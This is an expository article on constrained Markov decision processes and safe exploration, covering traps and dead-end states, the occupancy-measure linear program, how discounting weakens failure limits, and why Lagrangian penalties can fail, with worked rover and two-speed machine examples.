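# Constrained Markov decision processes and exploration that avoids unrecoverable states

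## Decision problems in which some states cannot be left

Constrained Markov decision processes and safe exploration are related theories of how to act over many steps without ending up in a state the actor can never leave. The first covers planning under explicit limits on risk, and the second covers learning how an unfamiliar environment works without causing damage. Both are based on the Markov decision process (MDP).

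### The model

In a Markov decision process (MDP), an agent (the program, controller or person making the choices) takes an action in each state, receives a numerical reward and moves to a next state. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) models a Mars rover as a decision problem in which each state is a square of ground 20 metres on a side and each action is an attempt to drive to a neighbouring square. The model allows a move only if the slope is between 45 degrees down and 5 degrees up, so the rover can descend many slopes that it cannot climb back up. Signals from Earth take 16.6 minutes to arrive, and the rover can cover about 20 metres in that time, so nobody on Earth can intervene when it reaches the edge of a crater. A designer might give this rover a reward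 of 1 for each step it spends gathering useful data and 0 for every other step.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state or after each history. The value of a policy from a state s is the reward it collects from there on, on average. Since an endless sum can be infinite, most authors discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

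Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) point out in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is called the effective horizon. For γ = 0.999, the effective horizon is 1,000 steps.

Discounting can also be interpreted as a probability of survival. Moldovan and Abbeel multiply every transition probability by γ and assign the remaining probability to an "end" state that the agent never leaves. The discount of 0.999 they used for Mars therefore means that the run has a 1-in-1,000 chance of stopping at every step.

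The choice of γ determines how much a future catastrophe counts, because discounting shrinks distant losses along with distant rewards. With γ = 0.99, a rover that earns a reward of 1 per step has a total discounted value of 100. If it gets stuck forever at step 500 and earns nothing more, the discounted loss is only about 0.66. A planner that maximises discounted value would accept that outcome in return for one extra unit of reward today. The main alternative is to maximise the long-run average reward per step, called the gain. A temporary loss of reward doesn't change the gain, but getting stuck forever reduces the rover's gain from 1 to 0.

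### Absorbing states, failure states and traps

An absorbing state is one that the agent can enter but never leave. Many are harmless, since modellers routinely use them to represent the ordinary end of a task. A failure state is an absorbing state that counts as a catastrophe, such as the rover lying on its back or, in Moldovan and Abbeel's other example, a model helicopter that has crashed and cannot recover on its own. A policy's failure probability is its chance of entering a failure state within a stated horizon. A constrained MDP combines a reward to maximize with a limit on that probability or on some other expected cost.

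Labelling the failure states does not catch every unrecoverable situation. An intact rover at the bottom of a crater whose 10-degree walls it cannot climb can still drive around and send back pictures of the crater floor, but it can never reach the rest of the planet. None of the squares in the crater is absorbing, and the designer may not have thought to list any of them as a failure. Such a place is called a trap, which is a state or set of states from which the agent can never regain the value it lost by entering.

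A trap can also be a series of states that leads inevitably to failure. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) defines a "dead-end" as a state from which a bad final outcome is certain whatever the agent does next, even if that outcome is many steps away. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to intensive care and shows how to find such states with standard MDP methods. If entering a bad final state gives a reward of −1, everything else gives 0, and rewards are not discounted, then the negative of a state's optimal value is the smallest failure probability any policy can achieve from there. This probability equals 1 exactly at the dead-ends.

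They applied their method to the records of patients with sepsis and estimated that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients had reduced the chance of survival, in some cases as early as 24 hours before death. The percentage is somewhat uncertain because it comes from neural networks trained on past records, and nobody could go back and try the other treatment. Whatever the exact figure, the last moment at which a choice still matters can come long before the failure, so an alarm that sounds only at the failure state is too late to help.

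### Environments that forgive mistakes and environments that do not

Whether an MDP has traps depends on which states the agent can reach from which others. Moldovan and Abbeel call an MDP ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy, which informally means that it can eventually recover from any mistake.

"Ergodic" has a stricter meaning elsewhere, which causes confusion. In *REGAL*, Bartlett and Tewari (2012) call an MDP ergodic only if every state can be reached from every other under *every* policy. They call it communicating if, for each pair of states, *some* policy leads from one to the other. Work on safe exploration therefore uses "ergodic" for what most theorists call communicating. The weaker condition is the relevant one for safety, because a rover only needs to be able to drive home, even if some policies would have it drive in circles forever.

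Weakly communicating MDPs are a slightly broader class that also allows states the agent leaves for good no matter what it does. For example, a lander passes through the upper atmosphere once and cannot return, whatever actions it takes.

Problems with real traps fall outside that class. They are usually called multichain, although *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2026) follows a convention under which every MDP is multichain and the reversible ones are special cases. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) is concerned with the irreversible cases, where it may be impossible to leave a region, or to return to it after leaving. Its examples are a slope too steep to climb again and a risky route that damages the machine's components, and it treats essentially any real system with irrevocable decisions as multichain.

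The mathematics shows where the irrevocability sits. Write g(s) for the best long-run average reward attainable from state s. In a multichain MDP it must satisfy

g(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) g(s′)

where the sum runs over next states s′. An action that attains the maximum preserves, on average, the best future still open to the agent. Any other action gives part of that future away, and nothing the agent does later can be expected to win it back. In a communicating MDP g is the same number everywhere, so every action attains the maximum and the equation is empty. Standard theory for such MDPs drops it, and with it the only part of the optimality conditions that deals with permanent loss.

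### Exploration, and why its proofs need a way back

So far the transition probabilities have been given. In reinforcement learning, the agent must learn them by acting. Exploration means taking actions to gain information rather than to collect rewards they are already known to bring. The most common method is an exploration bonus, an artificial reward added to actions whose results the agent has rarely seen.

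R-MAX (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002), the classic case, starts with a fictitious model in which every action in every state always yields the largest possible reward. The agent computes the best plan for this model and follows it for T steps, where T is roughly the time a good policy needs for its average reward to approach its long-run value. The agent also counts where each action leads. Once it has enough observations of an action in a given state, it replaces the fictitious entry with the observed frequencies and plans again.

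This provably works because, over any T steps, the plan either earns within α of the optimum or has a probability of at least α/Rmax of trying something unknown, where Rmax is the largest reward. The number of unknown entries is finite, so exploration must stop after a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. After that, the agent performs nearly as well as possible.

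In the proof, "enough observations" means at least (4NTRmax/ε)³ visits for each entry, where N is the number of states and ε the permitted error. With 100 states, T = 100, Rmax = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 6.4 × 10¹⁶ visits. Nobody would use this figure in practice, but the proof relies on the agent learning what an action does by returning to the same state and trying it many times. An agent that drives off a cliff cannot return, so it observes the result only once.

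Brafman and Tennenholtz describe a state in which one action is right and any other leads somewhere of very low value, and they note that a learner without prior knowledge cannot be expected to guess the right one. They therefore score a policy by its value from the worst starting state. If a rover can fall into a crater it cannot leave, the benchmark is what a policy can earn from the bottom of the crater. The theorem still holds for a rover that has fallen in, but it guarantees nothing useful. They thought their results were mainly of interest where the agent can get from any state to any other.

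The bonus also makes matters worse, because it places fictitious rewards on the unseen crater floor. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's small grid worlds, an explorer adapted from R-MAX takes an unsafe action on its third step and gets stuck with most of its task undone.

Later theory measures learners by regret, the total reward a learner loses compared with a reference policy. The same assumption enters through the diameter D of an MDP, which is the longest expected time the agent needs to get from one state to another using the best policy for that trip. Roughly, D measures how long it takes to recover from a mistake. For an MDP with S states and A actions, Bartlett and Tewari cite a bound by Auer and colleagues under which regret grows no faster than D·S·√(AT), up to logarithmic factors, where T is now the number of steps in the whole run. If even one state cannot be reached from another,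 D is infinite and the bound no longer limits regret.

More recent work has mostly kept the assumption. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) treats it as standard, and *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) relaxes it for constrained problems, but only to the weakly communicating case. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, argue that nearly all of learning theory relies on errors being recoverable in some form. Some papers reset the agent to its starting state at intervals. Others compare the learner only with what was still possible from the states it had already reached, so an agent that has made an irreversible mistake can still score perfectly by doing the best that remains possible. A learner without prior knowledge or help cannot drop the assumption altogether,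 because it cannot tell whether an unknown action is very good or fatal.

### How small risks add up

A per-step risk that looks negligible may not be negligible over a run. If the chance of failure is p at every step, given survival so far, the failure probability over n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001:

| Steps | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
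| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Moldovan and Abbeel's simulated Mars runs lasted 15,000 steps. If a rover had a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting permanently stuck at each step, about 3 rovers in 10 million would finish a run of that length. Keeping the total chance of failure below 1% over just 1,000 steps requires a per-step chance of about 1 in 100,000. Over an endless run, any constant chance above zero makes eventual failure certain, so a designer who wants a total chance of at most d must make the per-step chances shrink, for example d/2, d/4, d/8 and so on.

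The formula assumes that the risk at each step is independent of the others. Sometimes, though, one unknown fact determines the outcome of every step. If there is a 0.001 chance that the soil is too soft for the rover everywhere, and no other danger, the failure probability stays at 0.001 however far it drives. The sum of the per-step failure probabilities is an upper bound on the total in either case. Many safety proofs therefore use this sum, which is why their results are often pessimistic.

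Suppose that every policy has at least a 0.001 risk of crashing at every step, and that the crash is a single absorbing state. Because the risk accumulates, every policy eventually ends in that state, so by Lee and Ryu's definitions the MDP is weakly communicating, which is one of the well-behaved classes described above. The long-run average reward is then the reward earned in the crash state, and a learner that crashes on its first move matches the best possible average. A regret guarantee based on long-run average reward is therefore worthless here, even though its assumptions hold.

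### Three questions under one name

"Safe reinforcement learning" covers at least three problems, and a solution to one is often mistaken for a solution to another.

One problem is planning in a known model, where the transition probabilities are given and nothing has to be learned. The task is to compute a policy that collects as much reward as possible while keeping the probability of failure under a limit. The difficulty is computational. Any guarantee is about the model and applies to the actual helicopter only as far as the model is accurate.

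Another goal is to finish training with a safe policy. The agent learns from data, but only its final policy counts. Chi and colleagues describe the cleanest version, in which a simulator returns a sample next state for any state and action the learner asks about. The learner tries "full throttle, ten centimetres from the wall" as many times as any other state-action pair. A helicopter controller can crash 10,000 times in simulation and still succeed if its final policy is safe. On a real helicopter, the same training would end at the first crash.

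The hardest problem is to stay safe while learning, when every failure counts from the first step and there are no resets. Plaut and colleagues stress that a good final policy is no use if the agent does irreparable damage while learning it. Safety alone is easy, since a helicopter that never takes off never crashes, so a useful guarantee must also cover what the agent learns or how much reward it earns. Moldovan and Abbeel illustrate success with a novice pilot of a radio-controlled helicopter, who lifts it barely off the ground, sets it down again, and tries out the controls only at heights from which it would still land safely if the engine were switched off.

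## Constrained Markov decision processes and their linear program

The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the standard model for planning in a known environment under an explicit limit on risk. Eitan Altman put its theory into standard form in the 1990s. The theory turns the planning problem into a linear program, which means maximising a weighted sum of unknowns subject to constraints on other weighted sums of them. Efficient methods for solving linear programs have existed for decades.

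### The problem

A CMDP has finitely many states and actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a discount factor γ and a distribution μ over starting states. Each action in each state brings a reward r(s, a) and K different costs c₁(s, a), …, c_K(s, a), and the designer sets a limit d₁, …, d_K for each cost. The task is to find the policy that maximises

E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

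among all the policies that satisfy, for every k,

E[ c_k(s₀, a₀) + γ c_k(s₁, a₁) + γ² c_k(s₂, a₂) + … ] ≤ d_k

A policy is feasible if it satisfies all the limits. For a delivery robot, the reward could be the number of parcels delivered, and the costs could be battery charge used and collisions with people.

Both expectations are averages over all possible runs, seen from the start. Gan and Mandal (2026) point out in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that low costs early in a run can therefore offset high costs later, and that low-cost runs can offset high-cost ones. Without discounting, a limit of 0.1 collisions per delivery round allows a robot to bump into one person in every tenth round, or ten people in every hundredth round.

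The usual method of solving MDPs, working backwards from the end, fails under limits of this kind. It requires that the best action in a state depend only on what can happen afterwards. With a limit on cost, the risk the robot can take in one corridor also depends on the risk it took on the way there, and on the risk it would have taken in corridors it happened not to enter. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, describes these as cyclic dependencies. No single backward pass can resolve them, so the planner has to choose all the actions together.

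### Failure as a cost of 1

To limit the failure probability with a CMDP, the designer sets the cost to 1 when the agent enters a failure state and 0 otherwise. The agent incurs this cost at most once, so without discounting the expected total cost equals the failure probability, and d = 0.01 limits the chance of ever failing to 1%. *Risk-aware UAV-UGV Rendezvous with Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2022) uses exactly this cost to plan for a drone that has to meet a ground vehicle. Fatemi and colleagues' method for finding dead-ends does the same with a reward of −1 in place of the cost.

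Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, prove this as a proposition, except that they assign the cost to a dummy step out of the failure state, so that a run that begins in a failure state also counts as a failure. They keep the failure cost separate from the reward because it seemed inappropriate to them to combine, for example, a chemical plant's yield and an explosion that might kill people in a single number.

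Because only averages matter, the planner can count an action's risk when the agent takes it, by setting the cost c(s, a) to the probability that action a leads directly from s to failure.

For example, suppose a machine can run at two speeds. The slow speed earns a reward of 1 per step and never breaks the machine. The fast speed earns 2 per step, but each fast step has a 0.05 chance of breaking the machine permanently, after which it earns nothing. The failure cost is 0 for a slow step and 0.05 for a fast step. The discount factor is 0.9, and the limit on the discounted failure cost is d = 0.1.

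### Occupancy measures

The method works by changing the unknowns. Instead of looking for the probability of each action in each state, the planner looks for the number of times the agent will take it. The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected, discounted number of times that it takes each action in each state:

x(s, a) = Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)

where the sum runs over all steps t = 0, 1, 2, … A machine that always runs slow has an occupancy of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 for "slow" and 0 for "fast". Many authors multiply everything by 1 − γ so that the occupancies add up to 1 and form a probability distribution.

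The value of a policy is simply the reward for each action multiplied by the number of times the agent takes it:

V = Σ γᵗ E[ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] = Σ r(s, a) x(s, a)

where the last sum runs over all pairs of state and action. To get from the middle expression to the last one, write the expectation at each step as a sum over pairs and then add up over time before adding up over pairs. The same calculation gives each expected cost as Σ c_k(s, a) x(s, a). Reward and costs are therefore both linear in x.

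A policy's value is not linear in its action probabilities. If the machine runs fast with probability p at every step, its value is (1 + p) / (0.1 + 0.045p). The denominator grows with p because running fast more often shortens the machine's expected life. In larger problems, the value is a ratio of complicated polynomials in these probabilities, which is hard to maximise. Occupancies avoid this problem because they already include the effect of each choice on how often later choices arise.

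Not every table of numbers is a possible occupancy measure, since an agent can only act in a state that it has reached. For every state s′, the occupancies have to satisfy

Σ x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a)

where the sum on the left runs over actions and the one on the right over all pairs of state and action. The left side is the number of visits to s′. Some of these visits happen because the run starts there, which accounts for μ(s′). In every other case the agent arrives from somewhere else one step earlier, and the factor γ is the discount for that extra step. These are the flow equations, one for each state, and they are linear too.

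They are also sufficient, in that any non-negative numbers that satisfy them are the occupancy measure of some policy. To find that policy, divide the occupancy of each action by the total for its state:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ x(s, b)

where the sum runs over all actions b available in s. In a state with a total of zero, the agent never arrives and any action will do.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a short proof that the given numbers of visits to each state match those π produces. Once π is fixed, these numbers are the only unknowns in the flow equations, which have exactly one solution because γ is below 1. Both the given numbers and those π produces solve the equations, so they must be the same.

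### The linear program

The planner can now solve the CMDP without mentioning policies at all:

- Maximise Σ r(s, a) x(s, a)
- subject to the flow equation for every state,
- Σ c_k(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ d_k for every cost k,
- and x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair.

A problem with 1,000 states, 10 actions and one cost has 10,000 unknowns and, apart from the last line, 1,001 constraints. Some algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning the work grows only as a power of the problem's size. They also detect when no policy can meet the limits. The solution includes a Lagrange multiplier for each limit, which is the rate at which the best attainable reward would rise if the designer relaxed that limit slightly.

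For the machine, write x(slow) and x(fast) for the occupancies in the working state. The run starts there, a slow step always leads back there, and a fast step leads back there with probability 0.95. The flow equation is

x(slow) + x(fast) = 1 + 0.9 [ x(slow) + 0.95 x(fast) ]

which simplifies to 0.1 x(slow) + 0.145 x(fast) = 1. The failure limit is 0.05 x(fast) ≤ 0.1, so x(fast) can be at most 2.

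Substituting the flow equation into the value x(slow) + 2 x(fast) gives 10 + 0.55 x(fast). The value increases with x(fast), so the planner should use the whole allowance and set x(fast) = 2. The flow equation then gives x(slow) = 7.1, and the value is 7.1 + 2 × 2 = 11.1. Since x(fast) is 2 out of a total of 9.1, the policy is to run fast at random about 22% of the time for as long as the machine works.

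For comparison, always running slow is worth 10 and has a failure cost of 0. Always running fast is worth 13.8, but its failure cost of 0.34 is more than three times the limit.

### What the best policies look like

The best policy for the machine depends only on the current state and the coin toss. Such a policy is called stationary, and every feasible CMDP of this form has an optimal stationary policy. This is because every policy, even one that remembers past states and actions, has an occupancy measure that satisfies the flow equations. Dividing as above then gives a stationary policy with the same occupancies, and therefore the same reward and costs.

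This argument requires the reward and all the costs to have the same discount factor, since otherwise a single occupancy measure does not determine them all. It also requires the limits to apply only from the start of the run. Gan and Mandal show that if the limits must hold again after every history the agent might experience, the best stationary policy can be strictly worse than one with memory.

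Randomising, by contrast, is often unavoidable in a constrained MDP. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses actions at random. The machine has only two stationary deterministic policies. "Always fast" breaks the limit, and "always slow" falls 1.1 short of the attainable 11.1. In other problems the loss from not randomising is far larger and can equal the difference in value between the best policy and the worst.

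However, a CMDP with K cost limits always has an optimal stationary policy that randomises in at most K states. The reason is geometric. *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008) explains that the solutions of the flow equations form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat sides, whose corners are the occupancy measures of the deterministic stationary policies. A linear program always has an optimal solution at a corner, so ordinary MDPs never need randomisation. Each cost limit makes a flat cut through the polytope, and one cut creates new corners only on edges between two old ones. The policies at the two ends of an edge can be chosen to differ in only one state, so a policy on the edge needs to randomise only in that state.

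With K cuts, a new corner is a mixture of at most K + 1 deterministic policies. Denardo and colleagues show that the planner can order these policies so that each differs from the next in only one state. The agent can pick one of them at random before the run starts, using the mixture's weights, and follow it throughout. For the machine, the agent picks "always fast" with probability 0.29 and "always slow" with probability 0.71, which gives the same occupancies of 2 and 7.1.

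Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, prove the bound on randomising for problems with infinitely many states as well. They also show that there is always an optimal policy that stops randomising after some step and is stationary from then on, whereas an ordinary stationary policy may randomise forever. They mention this as an aesthetic advantage, but it is also a practical one for a machine that can break.

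### Why the starting distribution matters

In an ordinary MDP, one policy is best from every starting state. In a CMDP, the best policy can depend on the probability of starting in each state, even though the agent can see which state it is in.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses a two-state example to show that the optimal policy can depend on how often the agent starts in each state. The states are left and right, and only the first step counts. An agent that starts on the left can stay there, with zero reward and zero cost, or move right, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. An agent that starts on the right has no choice and receives a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. The average cost over all runs may not exceed zero. If half of the runs start on the left, the negative costs from the other half offset the cost of moving, so an agent on the left should always move. If three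 quarters of the runs start on the left, it can move in only a third of those runs. If all of them do, it must never move.

The same thing happens in the machine example. Suppose the planner has many machines, and half of them are already broken at the start. Broken machines cannot fail again, so they add nothing to the cost, and the whole allowance of 0.1 goes to the working machines. The flow equation becomes 0.1 x(slow) + 0.145 x(fast) = 0.5, and the best policy is now to run fast 49% of the time instead of 22%. The average over all machines still meets the limit, but each working machine now has a failure cost of 0.2. A limit on average cost therefore applies only to the average over runs, and a planner who wants to protect every starting state has to set a separate limit for each.

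### Why deterministic policies are hard to find

Designers often have good reasons to avoid policies that choose actions at random. McMahan gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. A company may also find it hard to explain to an injured customer that the machine worked correctly and had randomly chosen the fast action.

The problem becomes much harder if the policy must be deterministic. Feinberg (2000), in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, proved that finding the best deterministic policy for a discounted CMDP is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for any NP-hard problem. Deciding whether a feasible deterministic policy exists is also NP-hard.

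The proof reduces the Hamiltonian cycle problem to a CMDP. Given a map of N towns joined by one-way roads, the problem is to decide whether some round trip visits every town exactly once, which is NP-hard. In the CMDP, the towns are states and the roads out of a town are its actions. A deterministic policy picks one road out of each town, so a traveller who starts from home either returns every m steps, for some m no larger than N, or never returns. If each departure from home earns a reward of 1, the discounted total is 1/(1 − γᵐ) for a traveller who returns every m steps and 1 for one who never returns. Two constraints, an upper and a lower bound, can force this total to equal 1/(1 − γᴺ). The only deterministic policies that satisfy both are the Hamiltonian cycles, so a fast algorithm for finding a feasible deterministic policy would also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem quickly.

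With four towns and γ = ½, the required total is 16/15. A loop through only three towns gives 8/7, which is too much, and never returning gives 1, which is too little. A traveller who may choose at random can take the three-town loop with probability 7/15 and otherwise leave for good, which also averages 16/15. Random choice makes the problem easy because the traveller can meet the limits without finding a loop through all four towns.

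The hardness depends on having two competing requirements. With one cost and no reward requirement, the planner can find a feasible deterministic policy by solving an ordinary MDP that minimises the cost. Requiring a minimum reward as well makes the problem NP-hard again, as *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) proves for both finite and infinite horizons.

McMahan found a polynomial-time algorithm that computes a nearly optimal deterministic policy within the cost limit. The designer can make the gap from the optimal reward as small as they like, but the computation takes longer as the gap shrinks. The algorithm searches for the lowest-cost policy that achieves a required reward. It includes the reward still required in the state, and rounds these amounts to limit the number of states. The result settled a question that had been open for nearly 25 years,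 but only for problems with a single cost limit.

### What discounting does to a failure limit

The machine's failure cost is discounted, so a policy's discounted cost never exceeds its failure probability and can be much smaller. A failure on the first step costs 1, one on the tenth step costs 0.39, and one on the fiftieth costs less than 0.006.

Moldovan and Abbeel interpret the discount as a probability 1 − γ that the run stops after each step. Under this interpretation, the discounted failure cost is exactly the probability that the machine fails before the run stops, because the agent can take t + 1 steps with probability γᵗ, and discounting gives a failure on step t + 1 the same weight. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) prove the corresponding result in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* for an agent that does not know which of several tasks it faces. They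 start discounting one step earlier, so the machine's cost would be 0.09 under their definition instead of 0.1.

With γ = 0.9, such a run lasts 10 steps on average, so the limit d = 0.1 permits a 10% chance of failure per run. A designer who meant a 10% chance of ever failing has set the wrong limit. Running fast 22% of the time carries a failure risk of 1.1% per step, so the machine has a 50% chance of breaking within 63 steps and a 99.6% chance of breaking within 500. It is certain to break in the long run, even though the policy meets the limit and is the optimal solution of the linear program.

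*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the discounted survival probability as a weighted average of the survival probabilities at every horizon, with weights that shrink geometrically. This average can be high even when the process is certain to fail later. The paper considers a process that is certain to survive up to some step and certain not to survive beyond it. For example, with γ = 0.9, a machine that is certain to break on its 23rd step has a discounted failure cost of 0.9²², or about 0.098, which is within the limit.

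The discounted limit still bounds the chance of failure over short horizons. A failure within the first n steps adds at least γⁿ⁻¹ to the discounted cost, so its probability is at most d/γⁿ⁻¹. For the machine, this bound is 26% over 10 steps and 91% over 22 steps. Beyond that it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. With γ = 0.999 and the same d, the chance of failure over 1,000 steps is at most 27%. A designer who has to use a discount can choose γ and d so that the bound is acceptable over the machine's required lifetime.

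Even the exact occupancies do not determine the failure probability. The three policies below all have occupancies of 7.1 and 2, so the linear program treats them as the same solution:

| Policy | Value | Discounted failure cost | Chance of ever failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run fast with probability 22% at every step | 11.1 | 0.1 | 100% |
| Toss one coin at the start: always fast (29%) or always slow (71%) | 11.1 | 0.1 | 29% |
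| Run fast for two steps, then with probability 20% on the third, then always slow | 11.1 | 0.1 | 10.6% |

The last policy stops randomising after the third step, so it is of the kind that Feinberg and Shwartz proved must exist. It takes nearly all of its risk at the beginning, when discounting reduces the weight of that risk little or not at all, and takes none from the fourth step on. The stationary policy from the linear program spreads its risk over the whole future, most of which has little weight in the discounted cost. In this example, the standard method selects the most dangerous of three policies that it cannot distinguish.

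One remedy is to discount the reward but not the failure cost, so that d limits the chance of ever failing. Stationary policies are then no longer enough. Any stationary policy that sometimes runs fast will eventually break the machine, so under a 10% limit the only feasible stationary policy is "always slow", which is worth 10. Running fast for two steps and slow forever after fails with probability 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% and is worth 11.02. To find such a policy, the planner has to include the time, or the risk already taken, in the state.

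Removing the discount from the reward as well can make the occupancies infinite. For example, a machine that always runs slow takes infinitely many slow steps. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, derived a linear program for undiscounted problems that are transient, meaning that the agent spends only a finite expected time in the states that matter before the run ends. A planner can make the machine's problem transient by giving it a fixed working life of, say, 1,000 steps and counting the steps in the state. The expected failure cost is then the true probability of failure within that life, but the linear program is 1,000 times as large.

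## Penalties, Lagrange multipliers and the limits of a single reward

Many designers discourage failure without a constraint by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the agent enters a failure state, then solving an ordinary MDP. This is easier than solving a CMDP because the usual backward methods work. Whether a large enough penalty can replace the constraint depends on how much risk the designer will tolerate.

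### The price of failure

Write V(π) for the value of a policy π and C(π) for its expected failure cost. For a single limit d, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = V(π) − λ [ C(π) − d ]

The Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the penalty per unit of expected cost. L also adds λd, where d is the permitted expected cost. This term is the same for every policy, so for a fixed λ the policy that maximises L is the best policy in an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc. A fixed penalty is therefore a multiplier that the designer has chosen in advance.

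For the machine with a slow and a fast speed, the value is 10 + 0.55 x(fast) and the failure cost is 0.05 x(fast). With d = 0.1, the Lagrangian is

L = 10 + 0.1λ + (0.55 − 0.05λ) x(fast)

If λ is below 11, the bracket is positive and the best policy is "always fast". Above 11, the best policy is "always slow". At exactly 11, the bracket is zero and every policy scores 11.1.

The figure of 11 is the break-even penalty for a failure. A fast step earns 1 more than a slow one but has a 0.05 chance of losing future reward worth 9. The net gain is 0.55 for a 0.05 chance of failure, or 11 per failure. This penalty is in addition to the lost future reward, which the model already counts. It also matches the multiplier from the linear program, where raising d from 0.10 to 0.11 raises the best attainable value from 11.1 to 11.21.

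### The min-max problem and strong duality

The constrained problem is equivalent to a game in which the planner picks a policy to maximise L and an opponent then picks λ to minimise it. If the policy breaks the limit, the opponent can push L down without bound by raising λ. If the policy meets the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves the planner with V(π). The planner's best choice is therefore the best feasible policy.

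The dual problem reverses the order, so that the opponent names a price first and the planner responds. Every price gives an upper bound on the constrained optimum, because the planner could always respond with the best feasible policy, whose refund at least covers its charge. For the machine, the bounds are:

| Price λ | Best response | Its failure cost | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always fast | 0.34 | 13.8 |
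| 10 | Always fast | 0.34 | 11.3 |
| 11 | Any policy | 0 to 0.34 | 11.1 |
| 12 | Always slow | 0 | 11.2 |
| 20 | Always slow | 0 | 12.0 |

The lowest bound, 11.1, equals the optimum of the linear program, an equality called strong duality. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves it for constrained problems in general, even though the value is not a concave function of the policy. The proof requires Slater's condition, that some policy meets every limit with some margin. The main step shows that the best attainable reward is a concave function of the limits. Intuitively, this holds because an agent that can choose randomly between two policies can reach any weighted average of their rewards and costs.

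Without the coin, the equality can fail. If the machine may use only its two deterministic policies, the best feasible value is 10, but the lowest bound is still 11.1. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) points out that strong duality may also fail when the planner has to guard against a range of possible transition probabilities.

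### Why the right price does not give the right policy

Finding the optimal Lagrange multiplier, using it as a penalty and solving the resulting MDP can fail to solve the constrained problem, even when strong duality holds. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Csaba Szepesvári calls relying on this shortcut the scalarisation fallacy. The resulting MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy, but no deterministic policy solves the machine's constrained problem. At the optimal multiplier, the right mixture of policies must therefore tie with policies that are wrong. A solver given a penalty of 11 may return "always fast", which breaks the limit.

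Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move with probability 1/3, Alice's average winnings are zero whatever she does, so always playing rock is a best response. But if she does that, Bob can switch to paper and win every time. Only the uniform mixture gives him nothing to exploit. In the machine's case, the opponent who sets λ is in Bob's position. He gains by raising λ above 11 if the policy is "always fast", and by cutting it to 0 if the policy is "always slow". Only a policy with a failure cost of exactly 0.1 gives him no reason to change λ.

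The optimal penalty also barely depends on the limit d. For the machine it is 11 for every d between 0 and 0.34, so designers who tolerate failure costs of 0.01 and 0.3 would calculate the same penalty. A tiny error in the penalty moves the policy from one extreme to the other. *Risk-aware Path and Motion Planning for a Tethered Aerial Visual Assistant* (2020) describes the same behaviour in robot planners, which can switch abruptly between too much caution and too much risk.

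More elaborate penalties do not always help. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third place between them. Choosing at random between the two available moves in every state solves the problem. But if the designer gives each region a fixed reward, the agent either fails to spend enough time in both regions or settles permanently in one of them. The only exception is when all three places earn the same reward, which makes every policy optimal, including those that fail the task.

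### When a large penalty is enough

A penalty does work if the designer tolerates no risk and the agent can avoid all risk. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies deterministic systems, in which each action has only one possible result. It proves that any large enough finite penalty makes every optimal controller avoid failure wherever possible, while still performing the original task as well as the safety requirement allows. Likewise, if d = 0 for the machine, the correct policy is "always slow", and every penalty above 11 selects it.

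Discounting can make the required penalty very large. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1,000 for a failure 50 steps away is discounted to only about 5 when the agent chooses. Massiani and colleagues note that calculating the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible.

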